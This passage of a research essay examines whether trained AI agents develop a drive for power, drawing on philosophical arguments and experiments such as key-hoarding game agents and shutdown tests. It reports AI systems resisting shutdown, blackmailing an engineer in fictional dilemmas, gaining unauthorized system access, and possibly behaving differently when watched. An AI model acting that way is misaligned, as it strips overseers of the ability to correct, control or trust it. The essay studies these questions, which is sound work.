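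An agent can also seek power without taking it from anyone. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that the group would accept any suggestion, so each of them has absolute power over the toppings. Agents compete for power when they want different things and none will give way.

The philosopher Nate Sharadin raises a related objection, that extreme power often does little more for a goal than a moderate amount and may be far harder to get. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that taking control might be easy for an agent much more capable than people. They also distinguish open-ended goals, such as maximizing pleasure, from goals with an end, such as having fun tonight. Almost any amount of power would help with an open-ended goal. An agent with a better method can still seek power as well, just as people stay alive mainly by eating and drinking but also look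 after their health in less important ways.

These replies are good when agents have open-ended goals. They are weaker when an agent is made of heuristics, because a habit of finishing the current task is more like the limited goal of having fun tonight than the open-ended goal of maximizing pleasure. Tarsney doesn't find weak predictions reassuring. He writes that a 50 percent chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about.

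### Generalizing from many tasks

*The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, discusses a more direct way that training could produce a broad drive for power. Developers train AI models on a huge variety of tasks, such as writing an app, proving a theorem or designing a drug. If gaining power helps with many of them, a model might learn to seek power by habit, or to think about every task in a way that leads it to seek power first. It would then do the same in the real world, treating it as another task.

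Amodei thinks AI models could come to seek power but rejects the claim that they inevitably will. In his view, people who make this claim mistake a loose account of incentives for proof, and nobody can work out from first principles how a model will generalize across millions of training environments. He also thinks they assume a model with one narrow goal that chooses whatever means serve it best. Anthropic's researchers have found instead that models first acquire many humanlike motives and "personas", or characters, from a vast amount of human writing. Later training seems mostly to select among these personas rather than give the model a new goal. It can also teach a model how to do a task, so the model doesn't have to find its own means.

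He takes a more moderate version of the danger seriously. Models develop many strange behaviours, and some could be persistent, coherent and destructive. A model might imitate the rebellious machines of science fiction, or it might have a power-hungry persona, like a person who enjoys being an evil mastermind more than whatever the scheming is meant to achieve. On this account, a model could seek power without first reasoning that power is useful.

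The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On the Adolescence of Technology* (2026), calls Amodei's description of the pessimists a straw man. He says that power is useful for any goal it doesn't directly contradict, including a complicated set of goals. He thinks it is particularly useful to an agent unsure of what it will eventually want, and that an agent that followed moral rules or tried to be virtuous would also see reasons to become more powerful. He expects the psychological complexity of today's models to fall away as they improve, as he thinks it does in people who become very good at something.

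A reader's comment on the same post quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing advocate of the pessimistic view, who wrote that the number of things a superintelligence wants "bears zero relevance to anything". An agent that values each paperclip at 2 and each staple at 3 has as much use for steel as one that wants only paperclips.

Yudkowsky is right about agents that add up their wants and plan for the highest total, as long as more steel serves every want. But some wants, such as Thorstad's concern for fairness, count against taking other people's steel. Mowshowitz's comparison with experts is also weaker than it looks, because a chess grandmaster may play almost perfectly and be no more ambitious away from the board than anyone else.

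A deeper disagreement is whether capable agents must compare all possible means to an end. An agent that writes software very well might understand that controlling more computers would make its program more likely to succeed. But if training shaped it to write code, rather than to maximize the chance that the code exists, it could accept this argument and still just write code. Pessimists answer that when competition is fierce, an agent willing to use any effective means will outperform this one, so somebody will build it. That may be true, but developers would then be choosing to build such an agent, and nothing about heuristics in general would force them to.

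### Whether separate heuristics merge

Even an agent that starts with many separate habits and wants may come to unify them. In *Value systematization*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo describes how an agent might come to treat its earlier values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. His clearest human example is utilitarians, who start with much the same moral feelings as everyone else but come to care mainly about maximizing welfare, and see honesty or fairness as ways of promoting it. Similarly, a child who wants to win games may grow up to want large achievements.

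Ngo expects advanced AI systems to learn a mixture of values early in training. People approve of some of these, such as honesty, but welcome others, such as curiosity or getting access to more tools, only in some situations. Training may also reward a few by mistake, such as hoarding resources. While these values remain separate, Ngo expects the system to behave acceptably, because seizing power would conflict with many of them. The danger is that curiosity, access to tools and hoarding could merge into a single value of "gaining power over the world".

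The office agent has one habit for slow programs and another for locked folders. If training or its own reasoning replaced both with the simpler idea that more control is better, it would start collecting passwords even when no task needed them. But it could instead reach a different simple idea, such as asking people for whatever the current job needs. Ngo also gives benign examples, such as morality and cooperation with other AI systems merging into general benevolence.

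Networks tend to learn simple solutions that cover many cases, which makes merging more likely. But an agent that acts on its present values has reason to resist a large change in them, which makes merging less likely. Ngo calls this conservatism. He also describes an opposite process, "value concretization". For example, a system that valued resources in general might end up valuing only money if it were then trained only where money was available.

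Ngo's account is a hypothesis, and he had no examples of AI systems doing this even with their beliefs, let alone their values. People seldom feel any need to make their tastes in food consistent, and he thinks AI systems may need simplicity less than people do, because human brains have tighter limits on size and data. He also notes that acting on simpler values might require more complicated reasoning, so merging values might not make a system simpler overall. The process could plausibly turn heuristics into a broad drive, but nobody can yet say how often that would happen or which values would result.

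### Conditions for a broad drive

An agent that plans towards an open-ended goal can discover the uses of power for itself. For heuristics to produce a broad drive without such planning, training probably has to meet four conditions:

1. Tasks share useful steps. Gaining money, permissions or control has to help with many tasks, as earning money helped the woman who moved to a new town.
2. Tasks vary. If they are all alike, the agent can tie the useful step to features they happen to share. If they have little in common except that the step helps, a general habit is easier to learn.
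3. Horizons are long. Gathering resources is worthwhile only if there is time to use them, and credit for the result has to reach the early steps.
4. Penalties for taking too much are weak or rare.

Developers already train agents on varied tasks, and the tasks are getting longer. It is less clear how often gaining power helps with those tasks. An agent that proves theorems in a closed test environment may find nothing there worth acquiring. Varied training can also limit the situations in which an agent seeks power. Thorstad expects systems to make fewer mistakes about their goals as they encounter more kinds of environment, and training that included many situations where grabbing resources spoiled the result would teach an agent when to stop.

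Penalties can be surprisingly effective if they are large. Suppose, with invented figures, that each success closes a fifth of the gap between a habit's strength and 1, as it did for the woman, and that each penalty removes four-fifths of its strength. If trainers penalize a share *p* of the agent's attempts and reward the rest, the habit settles at an average strength of

*s* = (1 − *p*) / (1 + 3*p*)

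With no penalties, the strength approaches 1. Penalizing one attempt in twenty lowers it to 0.83, one in five to 0.50, and one in two to 0.20.

This calculation assumes that the agent can't tell which attempts trainers will notice. If it can, it may learn one habit for when they are watching and another for when they aren't, and the second could stay close to full strength. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes a more deliberate form of the problem. An agent with harmful goals behaves well because it predicts that supervisors would penalize it for pursuing them. The high reward it earns strengthens the goals that led it to behave well, and it seeks power openly once it detects that training is over. This would require planning and some knowledge of its own training, which learning two separate habits would not.

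Trainers could also rate each step an agent takes, not only the final result. The agent would then get no reward for a strategy to gain control that its trainers didn't understand or approve of, even if it worked. But trainers would also reject some good ideas because they didn't understand them.

A drive that meets all these conditions would be broad, but a modest amount of power or resources could still satisfy it. That would depend partly on whether the agent ever had more than it could use during training. The agent that learned to open chests kept collecting keys when there were plenty, much as the people in Hsee's experiments kept earning chocolates they couldn't eat. If resources are always scarce in training, an agent can do well without learning when it has enough.

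## How trained agents differ from humans

Premise 4 is that trained agents share the features that make people seek power. Testing it requires some idea of what training corresponds to in the human case. If training is like evolution, an agent's motives may have as little to do with its developers' aims as a taste for sugar has with fitness. If training is like a person's learning in one lifetime, the agent's motives should reflect whatever training rewarded.

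### Evolution or a single lifetime

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare training with evolution in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book about the danger of superhuman AI. The blog post *selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* summarizes their fourth chapter as arguing that evolution selected people purely for reproduction, yet people don't mind using condoms, so we have no reason to expect training a language model to go any better.

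Gradient descent, the standard training method, makes small changes to a network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that its output scores better. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, a supplement to the book, compares gradient descent with natural selection because both blindly adjust inner parameters to produce a required outward behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares expect this process to give an AI a large mixture of strange preferences. They argue that at least one of these will probably be open-ended, so the AI could always get a little more of what it wants by using more matter and energy.

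Quintin Pope, who helped propose shard theory, thinks evolution is the wrong comparison. In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, Pope (2023) argued against using human history to predict a sudden jump in AI abilities, and he has made a similar case about motives. Evolution acts on the genome, which sets up the brain's way of learning and its inborn rewards but passes on almost nothing the parents learned. The genome's counterpart in AI is the code developers write to run training. What a person learns is stored in the connections between neurons, and the counterpart of those connections is the network's weights, which gradient descent changes directly.

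On this view, each modern child is a new learner who eats ice cream, gets an inborn reward and comes to want more, so the taste for ice cream isn't a case of a trained system going wrong in a new environment. Without the reward, the child would not acquire the taste. Evolution had no chance to remove that reward because our ancestors never encountered ice cream, but developers can see what an AI does and decline to reward it. Pope admits that this isn't easy, since developers often use learned reward functions whose exact shape nobody knows.

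Pope also points out that our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could not have selected for rewards that taught them to value it. Carlsmith agrees in a 2025 essay from the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*. Language models, by contrast, learn early in training what honesty and harmlessness are. Carlsmith thinks this makes such concepts more likely to shape their motives, though a system can understand honesty without caring about it.

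Yudkowsky and Soares's best reply is that gradient descent, even though it changes the weights directly, does so based only on the behaviour they produce. The CoinRun agent that ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level learned the wrong goal within one "lifetime" of training. Pope can answer that this is evidence about neural networks and holds without any support from evolution. In a comment on *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Pope objects to attempts to "rescue" evolution as an informative analogy for other aspects of AI development.

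Pope is right about how evolution and learning within a lifetime work, so the latter is the better comparison for training an agent. But that comparison is less reassuring about the desire for power than about specific tastes, such as the one for ice cream. Many people learn within one lifetime to want money and control because these keep proving useful. Developers can choose not to reward an agent for stealing a password, but they can hardly withhold reward from every success that began with the agent getting access to something.

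Another difference is that people keep learning from their inborn rewards until they die, while most AI models stop learning from rewards when developers release them. The surgeon could have grown more ambitious with each promotion, or lost interest in committees that achieved nothing. A model that has stopped learning from rewards can't acquire or unlearn a taste for power on the job this way.

### Ambition and restraint from human text

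Language models begin by learning to predict human writing, which links them to human motives in a way that nothing in a child's upbringing does. Byrnes notes that a person who predicts the next word in a conversation still has to work out how to move her larynx to say it. A language model outputs the word it predicted, so for the model, predicting people and acting like them are almost the same thing.

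In its account of the *persona selection model*, Anthropic argues that AI assistants appear to behave like humans by default, without developers having to instil this. For example, Claude once promised to bring the company's employees snacks and said it would be wearing a blazer and tie. A model that picks up human traits can presumably pick up ambition too, since people write a great deal about careers, elections and wars, though they also write about turning down bribes and giving up office.

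Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that the good habits reflect much underlying friendliness. Their supplement points out that an AI can predict what drunk people will say without becoming drunk, and can likewise imitate friendly people without becoming friendly. This shows that imitation doesn't guarantee human motives, but not that a model's friendliness hides other motives. If a model acted like a considerate person in every situation, including when it could seize power, it would be hard to say what real friendliness would add.

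Some people who work closely with these models think they have turned out quite well. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger (2025) imagined choosing between what Claude 3 Opus would want after ideal reflection and what a median human would want. He called it a close decision and said he would probably pick Claude. Hubinger works at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and remains very worried about future models.

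Training an agent to imitate people can give it a desire for influence that it would otherwise lack, but it can also give scruples to an agent that would otherwise be ruthless. Imitation alone gives no reason to expect an agent to seek power more than people do, though developers may later train the scruples away or strengthen them.

### Rewards that someone chose

Nobody designed the rewards that people are born with, and parents can't remove a child's desire for admiration. A company can change what it rewards and train its next model differently. This should make power-seeking less likely in trained agents than in people, provided that developers notice the problem and know which part of the training caused it.

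Developers often don't know which parts of the training data gave a model a trait. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied three unwanted traits that Google's Gemini models had picked up, including confusion about the date and a tendency to blackmail people in a highly contrived test. Developers often train a model on answers written by an earlier "teacher" model, so the obvious fix is to delete the answers that show the trait. This often works surprisingly poorly. Having a different teacher answer some small sets of questions removed the date confusion and the blackmail, but leaving those questions out of the training did not. Something in the rest of the first teacher's answers evidently carried the traits, and Engels and Nanda could not say exactly what.

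Developers may also want AI agents to have some ambition. Carlsmith expects companies to ask for AI systems that pursue results over several years, since much valuable work takes that long. Such systems have more use for resources than one that answers a question and stops. But he sees no strong commercial reason to build an AI that cares about the whole future of the universe. An agent that wants a successful product launch next year might want a bigger budget, but it would have no use for resources far beyond what the launch requires.

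### Bodies, copies and allies

People's bodies give them needs and also limit them. The farmer in the example drawn from Hobbes stored grain because he would otherwise starve, but he could eat only 100 sacks in a winter. An agent doesn't get hungry or old, so it lacks a common reason for wanting resources. But if it does want resources, it has no bodily limit, such as a full stomach, on how much it wants.

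Time limits human ambition. A surgeon who needed thirty years to become head of department will retire before she can run every hospital in the country. An AI agent could in principle run for centuries and work much faster than she does. Whether this makes the agent more ambitious depends on its goals. An agent whose only goal is to finish today's task has less use for long-term power than a surgeon with ten years left to work, even if the agent could run for centuries.

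Copying changes what an agent has to lose. Carlsmith names four features that affect whether an AI will "go rogue", meaning that it resists human control in ways such as refusing to be shut down or taking over the world. These are how satisfied it is with its best permitted option, how averse it is to the forbidden actions themselves, how much it fears failing, and how much it wants the power it could gain. They fit into a simple inequality. Let *p* be the chance of success, *G* how much the agent prefers success to its best permitted option, *F* the cost of failure and *I* its inhibition about the act. It will try if

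*p* × *G* > (1 − *p*) × *F* + *I*

Suppose, with invented figures, that a general considers a coup with a 30 percent chance of success. Success is worth 10 to him, failure is a loss of 20 because he would be shot, and his conscience counts for 5 against trying. His expected gain is 3, while the expected loss from failure plus the weight of his conscience is 19, so he stays loyal. Now suppose an AI agent has the same odds, the same gain and an equally strong conscience, but other copies of it would carry on with its goal if it failed, so failure is a loss of only 1. The total against trying falls to 5.7, but the agent still doesn't try, because its conscience alone outweighs the expected gain. Without a conscience, the total would be 0.7, and the agent would try.

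Having copies makes failure matter less to an agent only if it cares about a result that the copies will keep pursuing. If it wants its own instance to keep running, a copy's survival would help little. Copies may also have different instructions and goals. And because they share the same weights, developers who catch one can infer what the others might do, and the company can withdraw them all at once. A failed plot could therefore be worse for an agent than for a general, whose execution doesn't remove every officer who shares his views.

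People also need allies to get power and keep it. Even a dictator depends on guards, clerks and tax collectors who might refuse an order or join his rivals. The same dependence lets foraging bands control their ambitious members. Today's AI agents depend on people even more, because people supply their electricity, make their chips and can turn them off. For now, this makes an AI agent less likely than an equally skilled person to succeed in seizing power.

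An agent that could run many copies of itself might no longer need human allies. A general who plans a coup has to recruit officers who have their own families and doubts, and any of them could report him. Copies with the same goal would have the same reasons to join, and they could do the work of clerks as well as officers. Such an agent would also have less need for a good reputation, which people value partly because they need other people's help.

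### Restraint without a wish for approval

Byrnes (2025) thinks future agents are likely to lack the conscience that made the difference in the example of the copied agent. In *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, he begins by noting that pessimists like himself, who think capable agents tend to seek power ruthlessly, need to explain why most people don't. He answers that Approval Reward, the inborn pleasure of being thought well of, restrains people.

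Even imagined disapproval feels bad to humans, which can lead them to follow rules when nobody is watching. Byrnes contrasts this with a robot whose owner secretly presses a reward button whenever she notices it following the rules. The robot would learn to want to be seen following the rules, but would have no objection to breaking them when she wouldn't notice. Almost all reward functions in reinforcement learning research are of this second kind, which Byrnes calls "behaviorist".

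Byrnes thinks approval also explains how people carry out long plans. Somebody who saves for three months to buy a car gives up treats, but she feels proud immediately and probably tells her friends about her progress. An 18-year-old who hopes to become a doctor has never experienced the rewards of being one, so pride helps her get through the chemistry classes. People therefore find it much easier to stick to plans that others would admire. An agent without Approval Reward would choose a plan for its results and have no reason to prefer an admirable plan to a shocking one that worked equally well.

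The same difference affects how long goals last. People often approve of changing their minds, and Byrnes thinks this is because their friends would approve. An agent that simply wants to cure cancer has a reason to keep that goal until someone finds a cure, since dropping it would make a cure less likely. Resources are more useful to an agent whose goal will last, so this also makes such an agent more likely than people to seek power.

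Byrnes argues that agents that learn mainly from rewards would have no Approval Reward unless programmers put it there. Nobody knows how, and even if we fully understood the human version, it might not work in machines that don't grow up with a human body, at human speed, in a human society. Language models do show some of the restraint that Approval Reward produces in people, because they learned to imitate people. Optimists find this hopeful, while pessimists expect the restraint to break down as models become more powerful, and Byrnes says he doesn't know who is right.

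His account makes it plausible that agents trained purely on rewards would be less restrained than people, but would also lack the ambition that comes from wanting approval. Which difference matters more depends on whether an agent has another reason to want power. An agent that plans towards an open-ended goal will still want power and will have fewer scruples about getting it. One that has only narrow habits may have neither the surgeon's scruples nor her interest in running anything.

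### Borrowed ability and original work

Byrnes (2026) expects the restraint of language models to disappear eventually, whatever happens to today's models. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, he argues that any AI able to do something very impressive, such as founding and running innovative companies for years, must find the right actions in one of two ways. It can either imitate skilled people, which brings their restraint along with their skill, or search for whatever actions lead to a desired outcome, which he calls consequentialism. He thinks consequentialism turns harmless objectives into dangerous ones. For example, if trainers punish an AI for lying, it learns to avoid being caught.

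Byrnes claims that language models get almost all their ability from pretraining, in which they learn to predict text, and that they can't go far beyond what people have written. He expects that either another kind of AI will overtake them or someone will give them the full power of consequentialism. In both cases, he expects the AI to be ruthless unless researchers find a way to prevent it.

Byrnes illustrates what he thinks language models can't do by imagining millions of them sealed in a box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. Humans have been through something similar, and invented writing, science and industry with nobody to copy. The models would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep, or their errors would accumulate. Byrnes argues that the ideas would have to be judged by their consequences, and that after centuries of this the influence of pretraining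 would have faded.

Results from 2026 are strong evidence that AI can do original work. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about how well computers can approximate the answers to hard optimization problems. The proof goes significantly beyond what humans had done. Computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the problem for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction.

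AI agents have also done well at experimental research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in other models, including deception and flattery. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, tried it and kept improving its scores on safety tests. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Agents that started with the researchers' ideas did no better than those that didn't.

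Neither achievement amounts to thousands of years of progress in a sealed box. In both cases, the AI or its developers could use a definite test to check what had worked, since a proof is either valid or not and the safety tests gave scores. Byrnes could say he had this kind of selection by results in mind. His narrower claim, that language models can't keep learning and building on their own discoveries indefinitely, is still open, but it is much less reassuring than the claim that they can't discover anything very new.

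Byrnes's claim about pretraining is harder to check, since a finished proof doesn't show which stage of training made it possible. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in November 2026 that the ability to reason without writing down the steps closely tracks improvements in pretraining, which supports his claim for that ability. But the papers he cites on the small contribution of later training date from 2025, and Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues note in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) that AI companies have since begun to expand training that rewards outcomes. Pretraining clearly matters a great deal, but the evidence no longer supports "almost entirely".

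If Byrnes is wrong about where the ability comes from, his argument gives more cause for worry, because models that already learn heavily from outcomes would be closer to the ruthless kind. One of his readers suggested that a language model might avoid this by keeping the human-like goals it started with while it searches for what works. People also judge ideas by whether they work, and their social instincts keep most of them from becoming ruthless. Byrnes's answer depends on the model's goals wearing off during long training on outcomes, whereas each generation of people is born with social instincts. Experiments can test whether a model's human-like goals last through such training.

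### Safe motives that aren't human

Carlsmith thinks it quite plausible that AI motives will turn out strange, but denies that they must be human to be safe. Yudkowsky and Soares worry about what would happen if an AI pursued slightly wrong goals with enormous power. Carlsmith agrees that this would be a disaster, and adds that even an AI with perfect long-term goals might take over the world to achieve them. He therefore wants developers to aim instead for an AI that follows instructions and turns down opportunities to go rogue.

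The motives that matter most for whether a trained agent seeks power are about actions, not outcomes. An agent that refuses to lie checks whether its next statement is a lie. It doesn't try to minimize the number of lies in the world, so it would refuse to lie today even if refusing led it to tell five lies later. Similarly, an agent committed to following instructions would obey an order to shut down, even though it could follow no more instructions afterwards. If it wanted to maximize the number of instructions it followed, it would have a reason to resist.

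Such an agent can still pursue distant results when someone asks it to. Carlsmith compares it with a virtuous person who works tirelessly to save children's lives because virtue requires it in her situation. The agent's inner workings don't have to resemble hers. Image classifiers make some mistakes that no human would, but people can still rely on them for many purposes. Similarly, an agent could refuse to seize power for reasons no human would recognize and still be safe, as long as it refused every time it had the chance to seize power.

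Carlsmith also answers the argument that one open-ended preference among many would be enough to cause a takeover. Such a preference might give the agent some reason to want more power, but fear of failure and dislike of the necessary actions could outweigh that reason. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares assume that taking over would have almost no downside for the AI. This assumption matters because if the general's chance of success rose from 30 to 95 percent, the left side of the inequality would be 9.5 and the right side 6, so he would attempt the coup despite his conscience. Carlsmith's case is therefore most convincing for AI systems of intermediate ability, which people can still stop, and these are the systems he is most hopeful about.

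The most serious difficulty with rules about actions is that a capable agent may find a way around them. If developers teach it not to lie, it may look for a route to power that involves no lies, and each added rule only excludes another route. Even an agent with the conscience of a very good person would pose this problem if that person's rules had gaps. Strange motives make the gaps harder for people to predict. Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic when he wrote the essay, still calls it extremely dangerous to rely on such motives in AI that is smarter than people.

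His reply implies that human-like feelings matter less than Byrnes's argument suggests. An agent doesn't need to enjoy approval if it has some other firm reason to refuse power, and developers might be able to train such a reason into it.

| Difference from people | Power-seeking compared with people | What could change this |
|---|---|---|
| It learned from human text | About as likely | Later training that weakens its scruples or strengthens them |
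| Developers choose its rewards | Less likely | Faults that nobody notices, or tasks in which power helps |
| It has no hunger or old age | More or less likely, depending on its goals | How open-ended those goals are |
| It can be copied | More likely if copies share its goal | Developers who withdraw every copy |
| It depends on people to run it | Less likely for now | Copies that replace human helpers |
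| It has no inborn wish for approval | More likely if it plans towards open-ended goals | Restraint from imitation or training |

### How far trained character carries over

Several entries in the table depend on whether a character trained in one setting holds in others. People brought up to be honest at home are sometimes dishonest at work, and models can also be inconsistent. Kutasov and colleagues investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Most of the models' safety training had consisted of ordinary chats, but in the dilemmas they acted on their own with software tools.

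The researchers concluded that the models had fallen back on what they learned in pretraining, treating the dilemma as the opening of a dramatic story and acting as AI characters in such stories tend to act. When the researchers gave the AI in the story a name other than Claude, it behaved worse, so its good behavior apparently depended partly on the name.

To reduce the bad behaviour, the researchers wrote thousands of similar dilemmas, kept about 10,000 in which the model had behaved well, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on those. The rate of bad behaviour fell only from 22 to 15 percent. It fell to about 3 percent when the training examples also included good reasoning about ethics, so training on refusals with explanations worked better than training on refusals alone.

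In another set of examples, a user faced a dilemma and the model gave thoughtful advice. The model never had to resist temptation itself, yet 3 million tokens (short pieces of text) of this advice worked as well as about 85 million tokens of the earlier examples. The advice also led to better results on a broader check of the model's behaviour. The quality of the advice was crucial. Without the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, the rate of bad behaviour was 19 percent.

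In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about AI characters who behave well cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent. Few of the stories resembled the test, and many were about ordinary difficult conversations. The improvement lasted through further reinforcement learning, which is relevant to Byrnes's expectation that borrowed restraint will wear off. But that reinforcement learning itself rewarded harmless behaviour. The researchers don't claim that their methods would protect a model that was learning to cheat because cheating earned rewards, which is the case Byrnes's argument is about.

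Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) also found that models trained on identical examples of good behaviour could end up with different values if they had first been given different documents about how an AI should behave. The same may be true of people, since a child told that honesty is a duty and one told that honesty is good for business can learn different things from the same honest act.

Models that do well on tests have still misbehaved seriously elsewhere. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests, because an outside company had configured the tests wrongly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes these and a further incident to poor operational security, but also to the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm for the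 sake of a narrow task. These models had run without their usual safeguards against hacking. This explanation doesn't assume that they wanted power for its own sake.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is more pessimistic about character training than Kutasov and colleagues were seven months earlier. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both could be right, because Kutasov and colleagues were reporting their most successful methods and Lindsey was describing the usual result. Kutasov and colleagues also worked mainly with older, smaller models, whereas Lindsey was writing about a period when newer models had become much better at solving problems without putting their reasoning into words. Developers can evidently train restraint that extends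 well beyond the training examples, but they can't yet rely on it in situations where an agent could gain real power.

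## What experiments on trained agents show

An agent with a broad instrumental drive seeks resources or control that nobody requested, does so across unrelated tasks, and persists when this stops helping. An office agent that asks for one password hasn't shown such a drive. The case would be much stronger if, without being told to, the agent gathered access while booking travel, sorting invoices and writing code, and carried on when the access no longer helped with anything.

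An agent with a drive for a resource keeps seeking it after it becomes useless, whereas a good planner stops. An agent that seeks power only when power is useful could still be dangerous, but its goals and circumstances would explain its behavior.

The same behaviour can also have different causes. Suppose the office agent tries to stop a technician from turning it off. This may be a habit it learned because training rewarded it for pushing past interruptions. The agent may instead be planning, having worked out that it can't finish its report if it is off. It may be imitating human stories in which a threatened machine fights back. Or the wording of the test may have left it unclear whether finishing the report takes priority over complying with the technician.

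### Keys, coins and shields

The clearest case of an agent seeking more of a resource than it can use comes from a simple video game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a small network to move through mazes that contained keys and chests. The agent earned a reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. The researchers then tested the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, where half the keys were useless. It routinely collected all of them before opening the last chest, which only delayed its reward. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the icons in the corner of the screen that showed the keys it already had.

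The agent was like someone who grew up during a famine and still fills the cupboards after moving to a rich country. It had never encountered a spare key in training, and it was no longer learning by the time it found one. It also resembles the people Mill described, who come to want money more than the things it buys, but a miser keeps saving despite years of evidence that he will never spend his savings. To match the miser, the agent would have to keep hoarding through many further rounds of training in which spare keys earned nothing.

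The agent collected spare keys without being told to and kept doing so when they were useless, though only in one game. The cause was almost certainly a learned habit. A plan to open chests would not have included collecting the extra keys, and the network had seen only mazes, so it could not have been imitating stories or misreading instructions.

More varied training can prevent such mistakes, but only if it includes mazes in which collecting keys and opening chests call for different behaviour. The training mazes already differed in layout, and that didn't help. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) gives the example of an agent that values keys for themselves. In a maze with 3 keys and 10 chests, it behaves much like an agent that values only chests, but in a maze with 10 keys and 3 chests, it makes long detours.

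A few such cases can be enough. In the game where an agent ran past the coin to the end of the level, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2 percent of training levels made the agent much better at pursuing it. But another agent, trained to find cheese in the corner of a maze, kept heading for the corner until the cheese had appeared across quite a large area.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a similar experiment on a resource that protects the agent. The agent gathered apples among monsters and could pick up shields, each of which destroyed a monster on contact. In longer episodes, agents trained on 25-step episodes collected more shields and fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step episodes. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had experienced periods without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200. An AI agent whose training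 tasks always left it short of computing time might likewise keep requesting more when it had plenty.

### Before and after reinforcement learning

When Thorstad described the game to GPT-4o, it answered that hoarding keys would be counterproductive because only opened chests earned points. Other researchers have looked for power-seeking in language models' written answers.

*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025), by Yufei He and colleagues, compared models whose training directly rewarded successful results with models trained mainly on human ratings. Its 76 tasks covered six kinds of behaviour, including evading shutdown, hacking computers and self-copying, and another AI model judged the answers. The models trained on results showed more of this behaviour. But the two groups also differed in other ways, such as their developers and training data, so the comparison can't show that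 rewarding results caused the difference.

Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, avoided this problem by giving the same 76 tasks to copies of one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, that its developers had published from successive stages of training. The last stage was reinforcement learning that rewarded answers a program could check, such as solutions to math and coding problems.

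| Version of the model | Answers showing the behaviour |
|---|---|
| After training on example answers | 25.0% |
| After training on preferences between answers | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final release | 11.8% |

A larger model from the same family also ended lower than it began, at 35.5 percent before reinforcement learning and 22.4 percent after. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that training on mathematics and coding problems with checked answers gives a model little reason to acquire resources or preserve itself. That fits the condition that a broad drive for power develops only when gaining power helps with the training tasks.

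Part of the fall may be due to a limit on response length. The researchers cut off every response at 1,024 tokens, and models often reason at greater length as this kind of training goes on, so some of the later versions may have run out of space before proposing anything. The scores are also uncertain, because a second AI judge agreed with the first on only 69 percent of answers on average, and on 55 percent at step 200.

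Some of the tasks almost ask for the behaviour they measure. In one, the model is organizing a climate conference that sceptics may disrupt, and the prompt asks for its planned actions, "including any steps you might take that humans may not immediately notice". Every version of OLMo answered the same prompts, so the wording can't explain the rise and fall on its own, but it may have raised every version's scores. Since the tasks also don't test whether the behaviour persists when it stops being useful, high scores would be weak evidence of a drive.

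Other tests lead the model even more strongly toward a particular answer. The prompt in *Survive at All Costs* (2026) asks a model for the thoughts it would show users and then for "true inner thoughts that will not be known by anyone". A model may invent a secret wish to survive only because the prompt asked for secret thoughts. *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) reports that longer prompts increased self-preservation language in 10 of 12 models, while more restrictive prompts reduced it in most of them. The paper attributes this language to models recombining what people have written about survival.

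### Shutdown before the work is finished

In 2025, Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour, had models work through a series of mathematics problems until a message warned that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Some models, most notably OpenAI's o3, sabotaged the shutdown so that they could finish. o3 sometimes did this even when its instructions told it to allow the shutdown.

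A team at Google DeepMind built a similar test and changed the instructions. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* gives these results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 attempts for each version:

| What the model was told | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% |
| To comply if a shutdown message appeared | 84% |
| That shutdown took priority over everything else | 100% |
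| The same, and that a newer model would replace it | 100% |
| To shut down only after submitting its answers | 100% |

The 7 percent compliance figure counts only runs in which the model immediately proceeded to the shutdown. In the other 93 percent, the model didn't always sabotage the shutdown, and often tried to submit its answers early or save its work. With the clearest instructions, o3 and another OpenAI model, o4-mini, also complied every time.

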